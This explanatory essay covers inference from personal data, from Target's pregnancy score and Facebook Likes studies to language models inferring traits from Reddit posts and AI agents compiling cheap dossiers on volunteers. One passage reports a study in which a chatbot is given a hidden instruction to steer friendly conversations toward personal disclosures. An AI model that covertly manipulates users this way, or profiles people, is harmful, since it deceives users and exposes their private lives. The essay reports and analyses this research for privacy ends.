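# Inference from personal data: who knows what can be learned, and who controls its use and disclosure

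## What big-data scholars argued about inference

Organisations that keep records about people can often infer things the records do not state. A shop that knows what a customer buys may conclude that the customer is ill or about to move house. Such inferences have become a standing problem in the ethics of personal data because most privacy rules deal with the moment when data change hands, and an organisation can draw an inference in private, years after it properly obtained the data. Between about 2012 and 2016, several scholars of "big data" argued from this that rules about who may receive data are not enough, and that the ethical task is to control what holders do with the data they have.

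### Target's pregnancy score

This literature repeatedly discusses the case of Target, a large US discount retailer, which the journalist Charles Duhigg (2012) described in *How Companies Learn Your Secrets*, an article for the *New York Times Magazine*. In 2002 two colleagues from marketing asked Andrew Pole, a statistician who had just joined the company, whether he could tell that a customer was pregnant even if she did not want Target to know. Shoppers seldom change their habits, but new parents do, and since US birth records are usually public, retailers start advertising to a family as soon as the child is born. Target wanted to reach women in the second trimester, before its competitors could know they were pregnant.

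Wherever it could, Target gave each shopper a code, the Guest ID, and linked it to every credit-card purchase, coupon, survey, refund, call to the help line, opened e-mail and visit to its website. It also linked the code to demographic details such as age, marital status, estimated salary and the time it took to drive to the store. Retailers could buy more data, including job history, bankruptcies and political leanings, though Target would not tell Duhigg which of these details it collected or bought.

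Pole started from Target's baby-shower registry, a gift list on which expectant mothers enter their due date. Target had both the due dates and the purchase records of these women, so he could check which purchases went with which stage of pregnancy. They bought larger quantities of unscented lotion around the start of the second trimester, and stocked up on calcium, magnesium and zinc some time in the first 20 weeks. Buying scent-free soap and extra-big bags of cotton balls, along with hand sanitiser and washcloths, suggested that the delivery date was near. Pole identified about 25 products that together let him give any shopper a "pregnancy prediction" score and estimate her due date to within a small window. He then scored every regular female shopper in the national database, most of whom had not told Target whether they were pregnant, and produced a list of tens of thousands of women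 who probably were.

Before using the list widely, the marketing department mailed advertisements to a small random sample of the women on it, and some reacted badly. The company then began putting unrelated offers beside the baby products, such as a lawn mower next to nappies or wineglasses next to infant clothes, so that the selection looked accidental. An executive told Duhigg that a pregnant woman would use the coupons as long as she did not think anyone had spied on her.

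In the article's famous story, a man walked into a Target store outside Minneapolis about a year after Pole built the model. He complained that the company was sending his daughter, a high-school student, coupons for baby clothes and cribs. The manager apologised, and called a few days later to apologise again. By then the father had learned from his daughter that she was due in August, and he apologised to the manager.

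The pregnancy project is better documented than the story about the father. Pole described the project in a public talk at the trade conference Predictive Analytics World in October 2010, and later explained to Duhigg how it worked. MPR News' *Target's deep customer data mining raises eyebrows* (2012) put his team at some 50 people. When Duhigg sent Target a summary of his reporting, the company replied that almost all of his statements contained inaccurate information, but declined to identify any of them. The father's story rests on one unnamed employee who took part in the conversation. Eric Siegel, who founded the conference and introduced Duhigg to Pole, wrote in a book that nothing substantiated the implied link between those coupons and the score. Piatetsky (2014), in *Did Target Really Predict a Teen’s Pregnancy?*, reprinted the passage and added Siegel's further point that a booklet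 that hid its baby products among other goods should not have caught a father's eye. That objection holds only if Target had already begun mixing the products, and Duhigg does not say when it began.

Even if every detail is true, the story is little evidence of how accurate the score was. Harford's *Big Data* (2014) reports the view of Kaiser Fung, a data analyst who had spent years building similar models for retailers. Fung pointed out that nobody heard about the women who received such coupons and were not pregnant, and he suspected that Target mixed its offers because it knew there were many of them. AI Incident Database's *Target didn't figure out a teen girl was pregnant before her father* (2020), a reprinted blog post, adds that when a pregnant girl received no coupons, her father had no reason to complain. Duhigg gave no error rate. The only probability of pregnancy in the article,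 87 percent, is for "Jenny Ward" of Atlanta, a shopper whom a Target employee made up as an illustration. A separate entry, AI Incident Database's *Target pregnancy prediction algorithm*, has since changed the real family's location to Atlanta as well. The case is still good evidence that a retailer set out to infer pregnancy from shopping and acted on the results.

### Data given, data left behind and information inferred

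In the Target case, the shopper is the data subject, the person whom the data, or a conclusion from them, are about. Target is the data holder, the organisation or person that keeps data about others and can analyse them. Mittelstadt and Floridi, two ethicists at the Oxford Internet Institute, divided the data holder's role in *The Ethics of Big Data* (2015) between a "data custodian", who stores the data, and a "data analyst", who examines them and need not store them; Target did both jobs itself.

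A data subject can supply data knowingly, as when a woman enters her due date in the registry, or as a by-product of doing something else, as when she buys lotion with a credit card. Both kinds are emitted data, meaning that they come from the person and record something the person entered or did. In *Critical Questions for Big Data* (2012), the media scholars danah boyd and Kate Crawford borrowed a similar distinction from the theorist Lev Manovich, who wrote of people creating data "both consciously and by leaving digital footprints".

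Inferred information is different in kind because it is a conclusion about a person that the emitted data do not state. Someone reaches it by combining those data with other knowledge. Target, for example, inferred that an unregistered shopper was pregnant by comparing her purchases with a pattern it had learned from other women. Such a conclusion counts as inferred information even if it is false, because the company can act on it either way.

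### What "big data" meant, and how privacy rules worked

The phrase "big data" never had a settled definition. The most influential one came from the analyst Doug Laney, who in 2001 described data that arrive in high volume, at high velocity and in wide variety. Others called data "big" if current computers struggled to analyse them, so today's big data might be ordinary in ten years. For boyd and Crawford, big data meant the capacity to search, combine and cross-reference large data sets, together with a widespread belief, which they called a mythology, that such data sets yield a higher form of knowledge. They did not treat size as the defining feature, because some of the collections people called big data were smaller than a traditional census.

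Companies were mostly interested in what Harford called "found data", the records left by web searches, card payments and mobile phones. These data were cheap to collect for their size and had accumulated for various other purposes. Enthusiasts claimed that with enough of them an analyst could do without samples, theories or questions about causation. Their main example was Google Flu Trends. Google's engineers used software to find which of the company's 50 million most common search terms rose and fell with influenza. The result tracked US outbreaks with a delay of a day, while the public health agency needed a week or more. A few winters later, it overstated the spread of flu-like illness by almost a factor of two. Because nobody had known why the search terms were correlated with flu, there was no way to tell when the correlation would fail.

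Privacy rules came from an earlier period. *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections* (2014), by Barocas and Nissenbaum, then both at New York University, traced the two usual protections to a 1973 report to the US Department of Health, Education and Welfare. The first, notice and consent, lets an organisation collect data about people if it tells them and they agree. The second, anonymisation, separates records from the people they describe, on the reasoning that a record does not threaten anyone's privacy if it cannot be tied to a particular person. Other rules limited sharing, such as the duty of confidentiality that forbids a doctor to pass on a patient's diagnosis. Nissenbaum had earlier given such limits a general theory, contextual integrity, which holds that a flow of information is proper when it fits the norms of the setting it comes from. All of these protections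 apply mainly when data leave the person or pass from one holder to another.

### Who made the argument

In 2012 boyd and Crawford wrote mainly about researchers who mined social media. They argued that people who post in public have not agreed to every later analysis, though such researchers tended to treat public posts as free for any use. Andrejevic's *The Big Data Divide* (2014) looked at the public at large and described an asymmetry between those who collect and mine data and the people whose data they target. In the book chapter *Big Data's End Run around Anonymity and Consent* (2014), Barocas and Nissenbaum argued against relying on consent and anonymity at greater length than in their shorter piece.

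Mittelstadt and Floridi's review, printed in 2016, is the best guide to how widely others shared these worries. In October 2014 they searched academic databases for works that mentioned both "big data" and ethics or morality, and got 365 results, including duplicates. They reviewed 78 works in full and kept 68, of which 36 dealt mainly with biomedical data. They marked each passage that raised an ethical issue and grouped the passages into themes, without choosing the themes in advance.

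| Theme | Works, out of 68 |
|---|---|
| Privacy | 44 |
| Informed consent | 34 |
| Power and control over data | 22 |
| Unequal access to data and skills | 22 |
| What big data can show, and how objectively | 14 |
| Ownership | 12 |

Privacy and consent are the most common themes by a clear margin. The figures measure attention, and a work counted toward any theme it mentioned, however briefly. Only 23 of the 68 works discussed ethics in depth and only 7 contained empirical research, so the review shows what scholars worried about but cannot show how often the harms occurred.

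### The argument in five steps

These authors each emphasized a different part of the argument, and none wrote it out as a list. Their combined claims are as follows.

1. Emitted data let others learn facts that are not in them. Target's records contained zinc and cotton balls, and from these its analysts concluded that a woman was pregnant. Barocas and Nissenbaum gave the general form. A company that cannot obtain someone's medical file, or cannot match an anonymous file to a name, may not need to. It can find out which easily observed traits go with a condition and estimate from those traits how likely it is that the person has it. The connection need not make sense to anyone. Andrejevic recalled that Republican consultants in the early 1970s had noticed that owners of Mercury cars were far likelier to vote Republican than the owners of any other make. They lacked the money and technology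 to exploit the fact, and their successors had both.

2. People cannot foresee those facts, and data holders are better placed to find them. Andrejevic argued that this is no accident, since the purpose of data mining is to discover patterns that nobody would have guessed. One example came from recruitment. People who filled in online job applications with a browser they had installed themselves, instead of the one that came with the computer, turned out to perform better and to change jobs less often. No applicant could have known that the choice of browser mattered. Nor would it help much to give people copies of their own data, because a pattern appears only when an analyst compares one person with very many others, and only the holder has the others. This is an informational asymmetry: one party knows, or can find out, relevant things about the other that the other cannot. Andrejevic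 also heard it described, as a feeling of powerlessness, in interviews with Australian internet users.

3. Consent and limits on distribution therefore do not govern what others learn. Consent to medical research has traditionally covered one study with a stated purpose. Mittelstadt and Floridi observed that big data exist to reveal connections nobody has yet seen, so that researchers cannot tell people at the time of collection what the data will disclose about them. For Barocas and Nissenbaum the trouble went beyond ignorance, because data from those who agree support conclusions about those who did not, an effect they called the "tyranny of the minority". Limits on sharing miss the inference for a simpler reason. Target could learn of a pregnancy from its own sales records without passing anything to anyone. Removing names does not help either if the company keeps a persistent code for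 each customer and treats the customer according to what it has inferred under that code.

4. What others learn in this way, or what they do with it, can wrong people. This step joins two claims, and the authors did not always separate them. One concerns being known: boyd and Crawford asked what it means for someone to be analysed without knowing it. The other concerns consequences. Andrejevic stressed decisions about health care, employment and credit, where a forecast about people of a certain type falls on one individual, to whom it makes little difference that the forecast was only probable. He imagined private insurers mining client data in order to cancel a policy just before the client needed expensive treatment. Mittelstadt and Floridi cited a case in which the harm lay in disclosure. In 2007 Facebook introduced Beacon, software that linked purchases on other sites to people's profiles,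 and it inadvertently revealed sensitive characteristics such as sexual preference.

5. The thing to control is therefore use, for as long as the holder keeps the data. Control of use means limits on what anyone who holds the data may do with them, including what they may infer. The time clause follows from the second step. If nobody can list the possible findings on the day of collection, a decision taken on that day cannot settle the matter, and Mittelstadt and Floridi noted that holders now design their systems to keep data in perpetuity. They also reported a proposal by the legal scholars Omer Tene and Jules Polonetsky for public debate on the merits of particular uses, some of which would require full consent and some none at all. Barocas and Nissenbaum took medicine as their model. A patient who receives a consent form for a trial can rely on the fact that a board of experts has already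 judged whether the trial is worth its risks, and the signature comes at the end of that process. With personal data the signature had been the whole process. They did not want to abolish consent or anonymity, and asked for a prior judgment about which practices, serving which ends, an organisation may put to people for their agreement in the first place.

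## How more can be learned from data than people put into them

Researchers have used two methods to test the first step of the argument, that others can learn things from emitted data that the data do not state. In the older method, an analyst learns a statistical pattern from people whose trait is on record and uses it to infer the trait in others. In the newer method, the analyst gives a person's words to a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text, and asks what sort of person wrote them. Both methods work, but how well depends on the fact being inferred and how common it is.

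### From a known group to a stranger

The older method needs people whose trait the analyst knows because they reported it in a survey, a registry or a profile, and ordinary data about the same people. The analyst looks for items in the data that turn up more often among those who have the trait than among those who lack it, and combines them into a rule that estimates the probability that a person has the trait. The analyst then applies the rule to people who never revealed the trait, as Target's statistician did when he went from the women in the baby-shower registry to the store's other female customers.

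Ordinary behaviour carries this much information because people's circumstances and characters affect what they do in many small ways. Personality researchers call the resulting traces "behavioural residue". The systematic review *What demographic attributes do our digital footprints reveal?* (2018) gives web browsing histories, language patterns, and numbers of posts and followers as examples. It also notes that investigators and marketers were inferring such attributes long before social media.

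Even a pattern that nobody can explain has to hold among the people the analyst applies it to. The method is most likely to fail on this point, because people in the known group often chose to join it. Women who open a gift registry may shop differently from pregnant women who do not, so a rule learned from registered women could fail for the others. The company might never notice, since it has no record of which of the others were pregnant.

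Personal information can be inferred even from data that don't record anything the person did. UNSW's *Think online ads are harmless?* (2026) reported that researchers at two Australian universities collected more than 435,000 Facebook advertisements seen by 891 users. From the advertisements alone, AI could assess a user's political preferences, education and employment status. Advertising systems choose what to show partly based on what they have already inferred about a person, so the advertisements can reveal some of those inferences to anyone who sees them.

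Researchers have inferred many traits from personal data. In *The AI Inference Problem in Privacy Law*, the legal scholar Daniel Solove (2026) cites an overview of 327 studies that covers age, income, health, religion, politics and sexual orientation, among others. A list like this shows that someone has inferred each trait with some success, but not how often an inference about a particular person is right.

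### What one clue is worth

Suppose that 2 percent of people have a certain illness. A clue, such as buying a particular product, appears in 80 percent of people with the illness and 5 percent of people without it. Among 10,000 people, 200 are ill, and 160 of them show the clue. Of the 9,800 healthy people, 490 also show it. An analyst who flags everyone with the clue therefore gets a list of 650 people, of whom 160, or about 25 percent, are ill.

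A second clue, as strong as the first and independent of it, narrows the list further. Independent here means that among ill people, and likewise among healthy people, showing one clue makes the other neither more nor less likely. Of the 160 ill people on the list, 80 percent also show the second clue, which leaves 128. Of the 490 healthy people, 5 percent do, which leaves about 25. The list now has about 153 people, and about 84 percent of them are ill.

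| Evidence | Ill | Healthy | Share who are ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 9,800 | 2% |
| One clue | 160 | 490 | 25% |
| Two clues | 128 | 25 | 84% |
| Three clues | 102 | 1 | 99% |

The same result follows from Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. In terms of odds it reads:

odds after the clue = odds before the clue × (how common the clue is among people with the trait ÷ how common it is among people without it)

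The odds start at 1 to 49. The clue is 16 times as common among the ill as among the healthy (80 ÷ 5), so one clue makes the odds 16 to 49 and two make them 256 to 49.

Many weak clues can together be strong evidence, because each independent clue multiplies the odds. A clue that is twice as common among ill people as among healthy ones raises the probability of illness from 2 percent to about 4 percent. Ten such clues raise it to about 95 percent. None of the ten needs to look sensitive, and anyone who holds years of a person's purchases or posts has thousands of possible clues. The quantity of data therefore matters a great deal, and a person who checks each item separately may find nothing revealing.

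Judging an inference requires knowing how common the trait is among the people the analyst has scored, as well as how strong the clue is. In the example, the clue picks up 80 percent of the ill and only 5 percent of the healthy, but 490 of the 650 people it flags are healthy. Healthy people outnumber ill people by 49 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces many errors. If 20 percent of the population had the illness, the same clue would flag 1,600 ill people and 400 healthy ones, so 80 percent of the people flagged would be ill.

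A list of people predicted to be ill may be useful even if most of the predictions are wrong. A retailer that mails coupons to the 650 people on the list reaches an ill customer twelve times as often as it would by mailing at random, and wastes some paper on the 490 who are healthy. An insurer that used the same list to refuse policies would turn away those 490 healthy people. A company's profit from such a list is therefore poor evidence that its conclusions about individuals are true.

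Real clues are seldom independent. If everyone who buys one product also buys another, the second purchase adds nothing and the probability stays at 25 percent. Most pairs of clues give a probability between that and the example's 84 percent, and an analyst who treats overlapping clues as independent will be too sure of the result. The absence of a clue is also informative. Of the 9,350 people who do not show the first clue, 40 are ill, so their probability falls from 2 percent to 0.4 percent. The analyst has changed the estimate for all 10,000 people, including those who did not show the clue, but has missed 40 of the 200 who are ill.

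### Facebook Likes and a figure that writers misquote

The best-known test of the older method is *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (2013), by Michal Kosinski, David Stillwell and Thore Graepel. More than 58,000 volunteers shared their Facebook Likes, which users give to pages, photographs, books or sports to show approval. The volunteers also provided details about themselves and took psychological tests, so the researchers had a large group of people whose traits they knew.

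The Likes formed a table with a row for each user, a column for each of some 55,000 Likes, and a 1 wherever a user had liked the item. *Ability Tests Measure Personality, Personality Tests Measure Ability* describes how the researchers reduced these columns to 100 components by singular value decomposition, which replaces a large table with a much smaller one while keeping as much of its structure as possible. Likes that tend to occur in the same people contribute to the same components. The researchers then predicted each person's traits from that person's position on the 100 components. Their results included 0.95 for telling African American from white users, 0.85 for telling Democrats from Republicans, and 0.65 for drug use.

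Each of these figures is an area under the curve (AUC), though writers often report it as the share of people whom the model classified correctly. If one user who takes drugs and one who does not are picked at random, the AUC is the probability that the model gives the drug user the higher score. Guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect model would give 1. Kosinski and his colleagues made the mistake easy, because their abstract stated that the model distinguished between two racial groups "in 95% of cases" without adding that each case was a pair. The mistake persists in recent work. Solove, for example, wrote that the researchers identified people's race correctly 95 percent of the time and inferred drug use with 65 percent accuracy.

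The single clue from the worked example shows the difference. In a random pair of one ill and one healthy person, only the ill person shows the clue in 76 percent of cases. In another 23 percent, both show it or neither does, and a coin toss decides the order. The clue therefore ranks 87.5 percent of pairs correctly, a little better than the Facebook result for party. It also classifies 94.7 percent of all people correctly, but calling everybody healthy would be correct for 98 percent. Of the people it flags, 25 percent are ill. Only this last figure is the probability that the conclusion about a flagged person is true, and nobody can calculate it from an AUC alone.

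The Facebook results vary a good deal in strength. Ranking 95 pairs in 100 correctly indicates a strong pattern. For drug use, the model ranked 65 pairs in 100 correctly, compared with 50 expected by chance, so its predictions are weak evidence about any one user.

For traits that come in degrees, researchers usually report a correlation, which runs from 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect one. In *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles*, Matz, Menges and colleagues (2019) predicted the incomes of 2,623 Americans from their Likes and status updates with a correlation of up to 0.43. The square of that figure, about 18 percent, is the share of the variation in income that the predictions accounted for. Adding facts such as age and sex raised the correlation to 0.49 at most. Personality is about as hard to predict. *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to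 models for diagnosing personal traits* summarises a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of earlier studies, in which the correlations between digital traces and the five main personality traits ran from 0.29 to 0.40. Such predictions can help a company rank a million customers, but they are too imprecise to establish what any one of them earns or is like.

### Language models do without the known group

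Until recently, the hard part of inferring a trait was finding people for whom it was already known. An analyst needed thousands of people who had reported the trait, along with their ordinary data, and then had to build a model for that one trait. A language model has already learned general knowledge about places, occupations, generations and turns of phrase from its training text, so an analyst can use it to infer a stranger's traits without collecting data about anyone else.

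*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives an example that later authors have repeated. A person writing under a pseudonym complains about always getting stuck "waiting for a hook turn" at an intersection on the way to work. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, concluded from this that the writer lived in Melbourne, where drivers make this unusual turn. In the terms of the worked example, the phrase is a strong clue because it is much more common among people in Melbourne than among people elsewhere. Unlike with Target's method, nobody had to assemble a file on Melbourne drivers to find this clue. The analyst also doesn't have to choose a trait beforehand, since the same model can estimate a writer's age from one remark and occupation from another.

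To measure how well this works, the researchers took a random sample of 520 public profiles from Reddit, a large discussion site, with 5,814 comments written between 2012 and early 2016. They used only comments from 381 forums where people were likely to mention personal matters. They spent about 112 hours reading the profiles and noting, where they could work it out, each person's age, sex, education, occupation, relationship status, location, place of birth and income. They then gave the comments to nine language models with a fixed instruction to infer the same eight attributes.

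The best model's first answer agreed with the researchers' in about 85 percent of cases, and one of its first three answers agreed in about 95 percent. The models cost about a hundredth as much as the human readers and took a 240th of the time. The researchers checked whether the models had memorised the old comments during training and found no evidence of this beyond a few common links and quotations.

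Like Kosinski's 0.95, the 85 percent needs careful interpretation. It measures agreement with careful readers, because the Reddit users never confirmed anything, so a cue that misled both the readers and the model would count as a success. The readers also recorded only 1,184 of a possible 4,160 values, or 28 percent, and could estimate income for only 53 of the 520 people. The result therefore applies to cases in which the comments contained enough for a person to reach an answer, not to everyone who posts on Reddit. On the other hand, the readers could see which forum a comment came from and use a search engine for the hardest cases, while the models could do neither. Models also outperformed earlier techniques on a standard data set in which the writers' true ages or sexes were known, although nobody had trained them for that task.

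A data holder can also actively seek out clues. In a simulation, Staab and colleagues gave a chatbot a hidden instruction to steer a friendly conversation towards remarks from which it could infer personal details. Models from 2023 could already do this. Users in such a conversation know what they are telling the chatbot, but not why it is asking.

Privacy researchers were slow to study this kind of inference. *Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) classified 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from leading conferences between 2016 and 2025. Of these, 92 percent dealt either with models that repeat their training data or with cryptographic protection for conversations, and less than 8 percent covered everything else, including inference. The paper also distinguishes inference from aggregation, which is the collection of stated facts scattered across many places, though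 the next generation of systems does both at once.

### Dossiers compiled by AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that can use software, including search engines, and carry out a long task without a person directing each step. It doesn't need a ready-made collection of someone's comments because it can look for the material itself. *Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that started from a person's name and affiliation and produced each profile in under ten minutes for less than three dollars. More than 90 percent of the facts in the profiles were accurate.

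Chen and colleagues sorted the facts in these profiles by how much work it took to obtain them. Some, such as an e-mail address, were stated on a web page. Others could be inferred from the context of a single source, as the city could from the hook turn. The hardest to obtain appeared in no source, and the agent inferred them by combining details from unrelated sources, none of which revealed them on its own. Strictly, only the last two kinds are inferred information, though all three may surprise the person concerned equally.

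The most thorough test so far is *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* (Paleka, Lermen and colleagues, December 1, 2026). It starts from the premise that privacy online has always been protected because investigating the average person was not worth the effort. Lawyers call this practical obscurity, meaning that information may be public in principle but still safe because nobody will spend the time to assemble it. The team built an agent that used only sources anyone can query online, including paid databases, and tested it on volunteers who agreed to be investigated.

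The study compared the agent with three professional private investigators, who were paid an average of $72 an hour to answer 88 questions about the families, relationships and whereabouts of seven volunteers. The investigators could use their usual tools, including paid databases and AI. According to an account in the Russian security press, *Интернет помнит всё, а ИИ знает, где искать. Эпоха цифровой анонимности заканчивается* (Antipov, 2026), they worked about four hours per case and answered 55 percent of the questions correctly, at an average cost of $284.

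| | Questions answered correctly | Average cost per person investigated |
|---|---|---|
| Professional investigators | 55% | $284 |
| Agent, small budget | 55% | $16 |
| Agent, larger budget | 78% | $70 |

The agent matched the professionals at about an eighteenth of the cost and answered 15 questions that none of them had managed. The sample was small, with seven subjects and three investigators, and the conditions handicapped the professionals, who could not interview witnesses or visit places as they normally would. The comparison covers desk research, where the gap is large enough that a few more investigators would be unlikely to close it.

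In the other part of the study, the agent wrote full dossiers on about 140 volunteers. The average dossier was 12,800 words long, with 12 photographs, and cost about $100. Eighty-nine volunteers read theirs in full and rated its accuracy at 8.2 out of 10 on average. Their median estimate of the human work needed to produce something comparable was 30 hours, which would cost about $2,200 at the investigators' rate. About 80 percent found at least one fact they thought would be extremely hard to discover, and 27 percent thought the contents could do serious harm.

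The agent inferred some of its findings rather than retrieving them. It reconstructed the dates of one volunteer's two relationships and found that they overlapped, exposing an affair the volunteer had believed well hidden. Another volunteer was sure that no website recorded the home address in the dossier and concluded that the agent had deduced it, as the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿 reported in *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026). Volunteers are not a random sample of the public, and the 51 or so who did not finish the questionnaire may have found their dossiers duller or worse than the others did. The volunteers also rated accuracy themselves, and while they are good judges of whether a statement about them is true, they cannot easily tell what the agent missed.

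Almost every dossier contained mistakes, with about 97 percent of the readers finding at least one. The team checked the dossiers of 20 volunteers statement by statement, judged about 3 percent of the statements false, and could not settle another 2 percent. Even a low error rate produces mistakes in almost every dossier because each contains so many statements. If a dossier makes 100 statements and each has a 3 percent chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is about 95 percent.

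Some mistakes were comic, as when the agent mistook a Facebook account for a family's cat for that of the volunteer's sister. In another dossier, the agent wrongly accused a volunteer of exaggerating professional achievements, which the volunteer thought could ruin a career. 爱范儿 reported that raters judged that 13 percent of the false statements could cause serious harm. A false statement among 12,000 mostly true words is more believable than the same statement alone, so greater overall accuracy can make the remaining errors more dangerous.

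The team also tested whether people can protect themselves by planting false information. It placed a handful of small untruths online about one volunteer, including an invented girlfriend. The agent cross-checked its sources and noted in the dossier that the subject seemed to be obscuring details on purpose. The girlfriend was the only decoy that had any effect, and checking that claim raised the cost by 5 percent. A test on one person proves little, but the result fits the expectation that a few false clues matter little when many true ones agree with each other.

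At $100 a dossier, an organisation could investigate 10,000 people for a million dollars. A stranger using an agent also doesn't need the millions of records that big-data scholars assumed were necessary to find revealing patterns, because the model already contains the general knowledge and the stranger can acquire data about the subject during the search.

### What remains hard to predict

Most of the facts in these dossiers, like most of the traits in the Facebook study, were already true when somebody looked for them. But a lender or an employer often wants to know what will happen to a person later. The best-known test of such forecasts is the Fragile Families Challenge, which Matthew Salganik and colleagues described in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020). It drew on a study that had followed several thousand American families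 since the birth of a child. The organisers gave researchers the data collected up to the child's ninth year and asked them to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades, the family's material hardship, and whether the family had been evicted.

The organisers scored predictions from 160 teams on families whose outcomes the teams had not seen. Some teams relied on theories from sociology, and others applied machine learning to thousands of variables. The score, R², measures how much a prediction reduces the error compared with guessing the average for everyone. It is 0 for no improvement and 1 for perfect prediction. The best submissions reached about 0.2 for hardship and grades and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. They did only slightly better than a simple four-variable model that used facts about the mother and an earlier measurement of the outcome.

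R² can also mislead, because its value depends on how common an outcome is. The same clue from the worked example has an R² of 0.18 when 2 percent of people are ill and 0.56 when 20 percent are. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* raises this problem with the challenge. Evictions affected 6 percent of the families, layoffs 21 percent and job training 23 percent, so the scores for these outcomes are hard to compare. A low score for eviction partly reflects how rare eviction is. The most important comparison here, between the elaborate methods and the four-variable model, is unaffected because both predicted the same outcomes for the same families, and they scored nearly the same.

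To find out why the forecasts failed, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 families from the same long-running study. Some of what had shaped the children's lives happened after the last survey the teams could use, so no analysis of earlier data could have detected it. Other influences existed at the time, but the surveys had not covered them or had recorded them too crudely. Richer data would help with these omissions, but not with later events such as a death in the family or a chance meeting with a good teacher.

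Richer data can help. In *Large language models predict cognition and education* (2025), language models used short essays by a group of Britons born in 1958 to predict their cognitive ability and educational attainment. The predictions were about as good as those from genetic data or expert assessments, or better. This suggests that the survey answers in the Fragile Families Challenge left out information that a person's own words contain. But education is a favourable case, because writing draws directly on abilities that people also need in school. According to the study, the results may not carry over to pupils today, in Britain or elsewhere. It also offers no comparable evidence about sudden events such as a layoff or an eviction.

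## Who knows what can be learned

Big-data scholars claimed that people cannot foresee what others will learn from their data, and that data holders are better placed to find out. This claim mixes several kinds of ignorance, some easier to remedy than others. It also needs qualifying, because when data holders collect the data, they may know no more than anyone else about what can be learned from it.

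### Four things a person may not know

Economists have studied unequal knowledge since George Akerlof's 1970 paper on the market for used cars, where sellers know which cars are bad and buyers do not. In insurance, the usual worry has been that applicants know more about their health than the insurer does. Inference can reverse this imbalance, because an insurer with enough data may estimate risks that applicants have never considered.

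An informational asymmetry exists between a data holder and a data subject when the holder knows a relevant fact, or could find it out with its data and tools, while the subject neither knows it nor could find it out with reasonable effort. A fact is relevant if it affects how the holder treats the subject, or would affect what the subject chooses to do. A company that has never analysed its records is still better placed than its customers, because it could analyse them. The asymmetry is a matter of degree because it depends on how much effort the subject would need, so it shrinks when investigation becomes easier for the subject too.

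Four kinds of facts are relevant: which data the holder has, which patterns connect such data to other traits, what the holder has concluded about the person, and what the holder does with that conclusion. In the Target case, each side knew the following.

| | Target | A pregnant shopper who had not told Target |
|---|---|---|
| Data held | Her purchases, and whatever else it had collected or bought | What she had bought, but not what else was in her file |
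| Patterns | About 25 products that together pointed to pregnancy | Probably none of them |
| Conclusion | A probability that she was pregnant, and a due date | That she was pregnant, but not that Target thought so |
| Use | Baby offers, deliberately mixed with unrelated ones | The offers, but not the reason she got them |

The shopper knew about her pregnancy, the most important fact in the table, better than Target did, but she did not know that Target had worked it out. A job applicant whose choice of browser counts in her favour is worse off, because she does not know the forecast or even that anyone has made one. A person could correct a false conclusion about herself at once, but she does not know that anyone has drawn it.

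Someone can know a lot about one of the four and little about the others. A woman who has read Duhigg's article knows that buying scent-free lotion suggests pregnancy, but not whether Target has scored her. The father in Minneapolis, if the story is true, saw the coupons and thought they were a mistake. A company that holds data may also not know what it could learn from it, because it never analyses the data, or it may act on a pattern that nobody there can explain. The head of one data-mining company told Andrejevic that no human could fully understand the connections its machines make.

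### Why the gap exists, and when it opens

The simplest cause of ignorance is secrecy, where the holder of the data knows something and does not tell. Target, for example, hid its baby offers among ads for lawn mowers and declined to say which personal details it bought. Disclosure would end this kind of ignorance immediately.

A lack of means to analyse data is harder to remedy than a lack of access to it. In 2012 Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web, called for people to be able to get their own data and mine it for their own benefit. Andrejevic replied that patterns appear only in many people's data, and that individuals would lack the storage and processing power to use that data even with access to it. *My Data, My Choice?*, an interview study of German patient organisations, found that the organisations generally lacked the knowledge, skills and technology that researchers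 and biotechnology firms had for working with data. Some interviewees had to ask what "Big Data" meant.

Sometimes nobody can disclose what could be inferred from personal data, because nobody knows it yet. Suppose a shop records a customer's purchases in January, and in June its analyst discovers that people who buy those items often develop a certain illness. The shop can now draw a conclusion about her that it could not draw before, although she has given it no new information. No honest notice in January could have told her what the shop would learn, because neither of them knew of the pattern then. But the two were not quite equal even in January, since only the shop had the records and could choose whether to search them.

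Someone other than the data holder may discover what can be learned from the data. The people whose old Reddit comments Staab and colleagues gave to language models could have expected a patient reader to infer a few things about them, but not a program to do it cheaply and in bulk. Reddit had done nothing to bring this about. Even a data subject who judged the risk correctly when they posted would have been underestimating it by 2023.

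The reason people don't know what can be learned from their data can also change. Before Andrew Pole compared the baby-shower registry with the purchase records, no one could have foreseen in detail the pattern he found. Afterward Target knew it, and shoppers remained unaware mainly because Target kept it secret. A holder can therefore tell people something specific only once it has found a pattern, which is usually long after they handed over the data.

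### The big data divide and its relatives

Andrejevic called the gap the "big data divide". Earlier, boyd and Crawford had used similar language for a gap between researchers who can get large data sets and those who cannot. Andrejevic's divide was between "sorters", who extract patterns and use them to make decisions, and "sortees", whose lives those decisions affect. On this view, the sortees' problem goes beyond missing data. Sorters act on correlations without needing an explanation, whereas the internet was supposed to give ordinary people power through access to things they could read and understand.

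The evidence for how people who are sorted using their data see this comes from a telephone survey of 1,106 adults in Australia, which Andrejevic's project conducted in late 2011. Of those surveyed, 59 percent said that websites collect too much information about people, 73 percent said they needed to know more about how websites collect and use it, and 96 percent favoured a law that would make companies delete a person's data on request. It is easy to agree when asked whether there should be a law, so the 96 percent probably overstates how strongly people felt. The 73 percent is more useful because people were judging their own knowledge. However, that question was about how websites collect and use information, and it did not test whether anyone could have guessed a pattern in the data.

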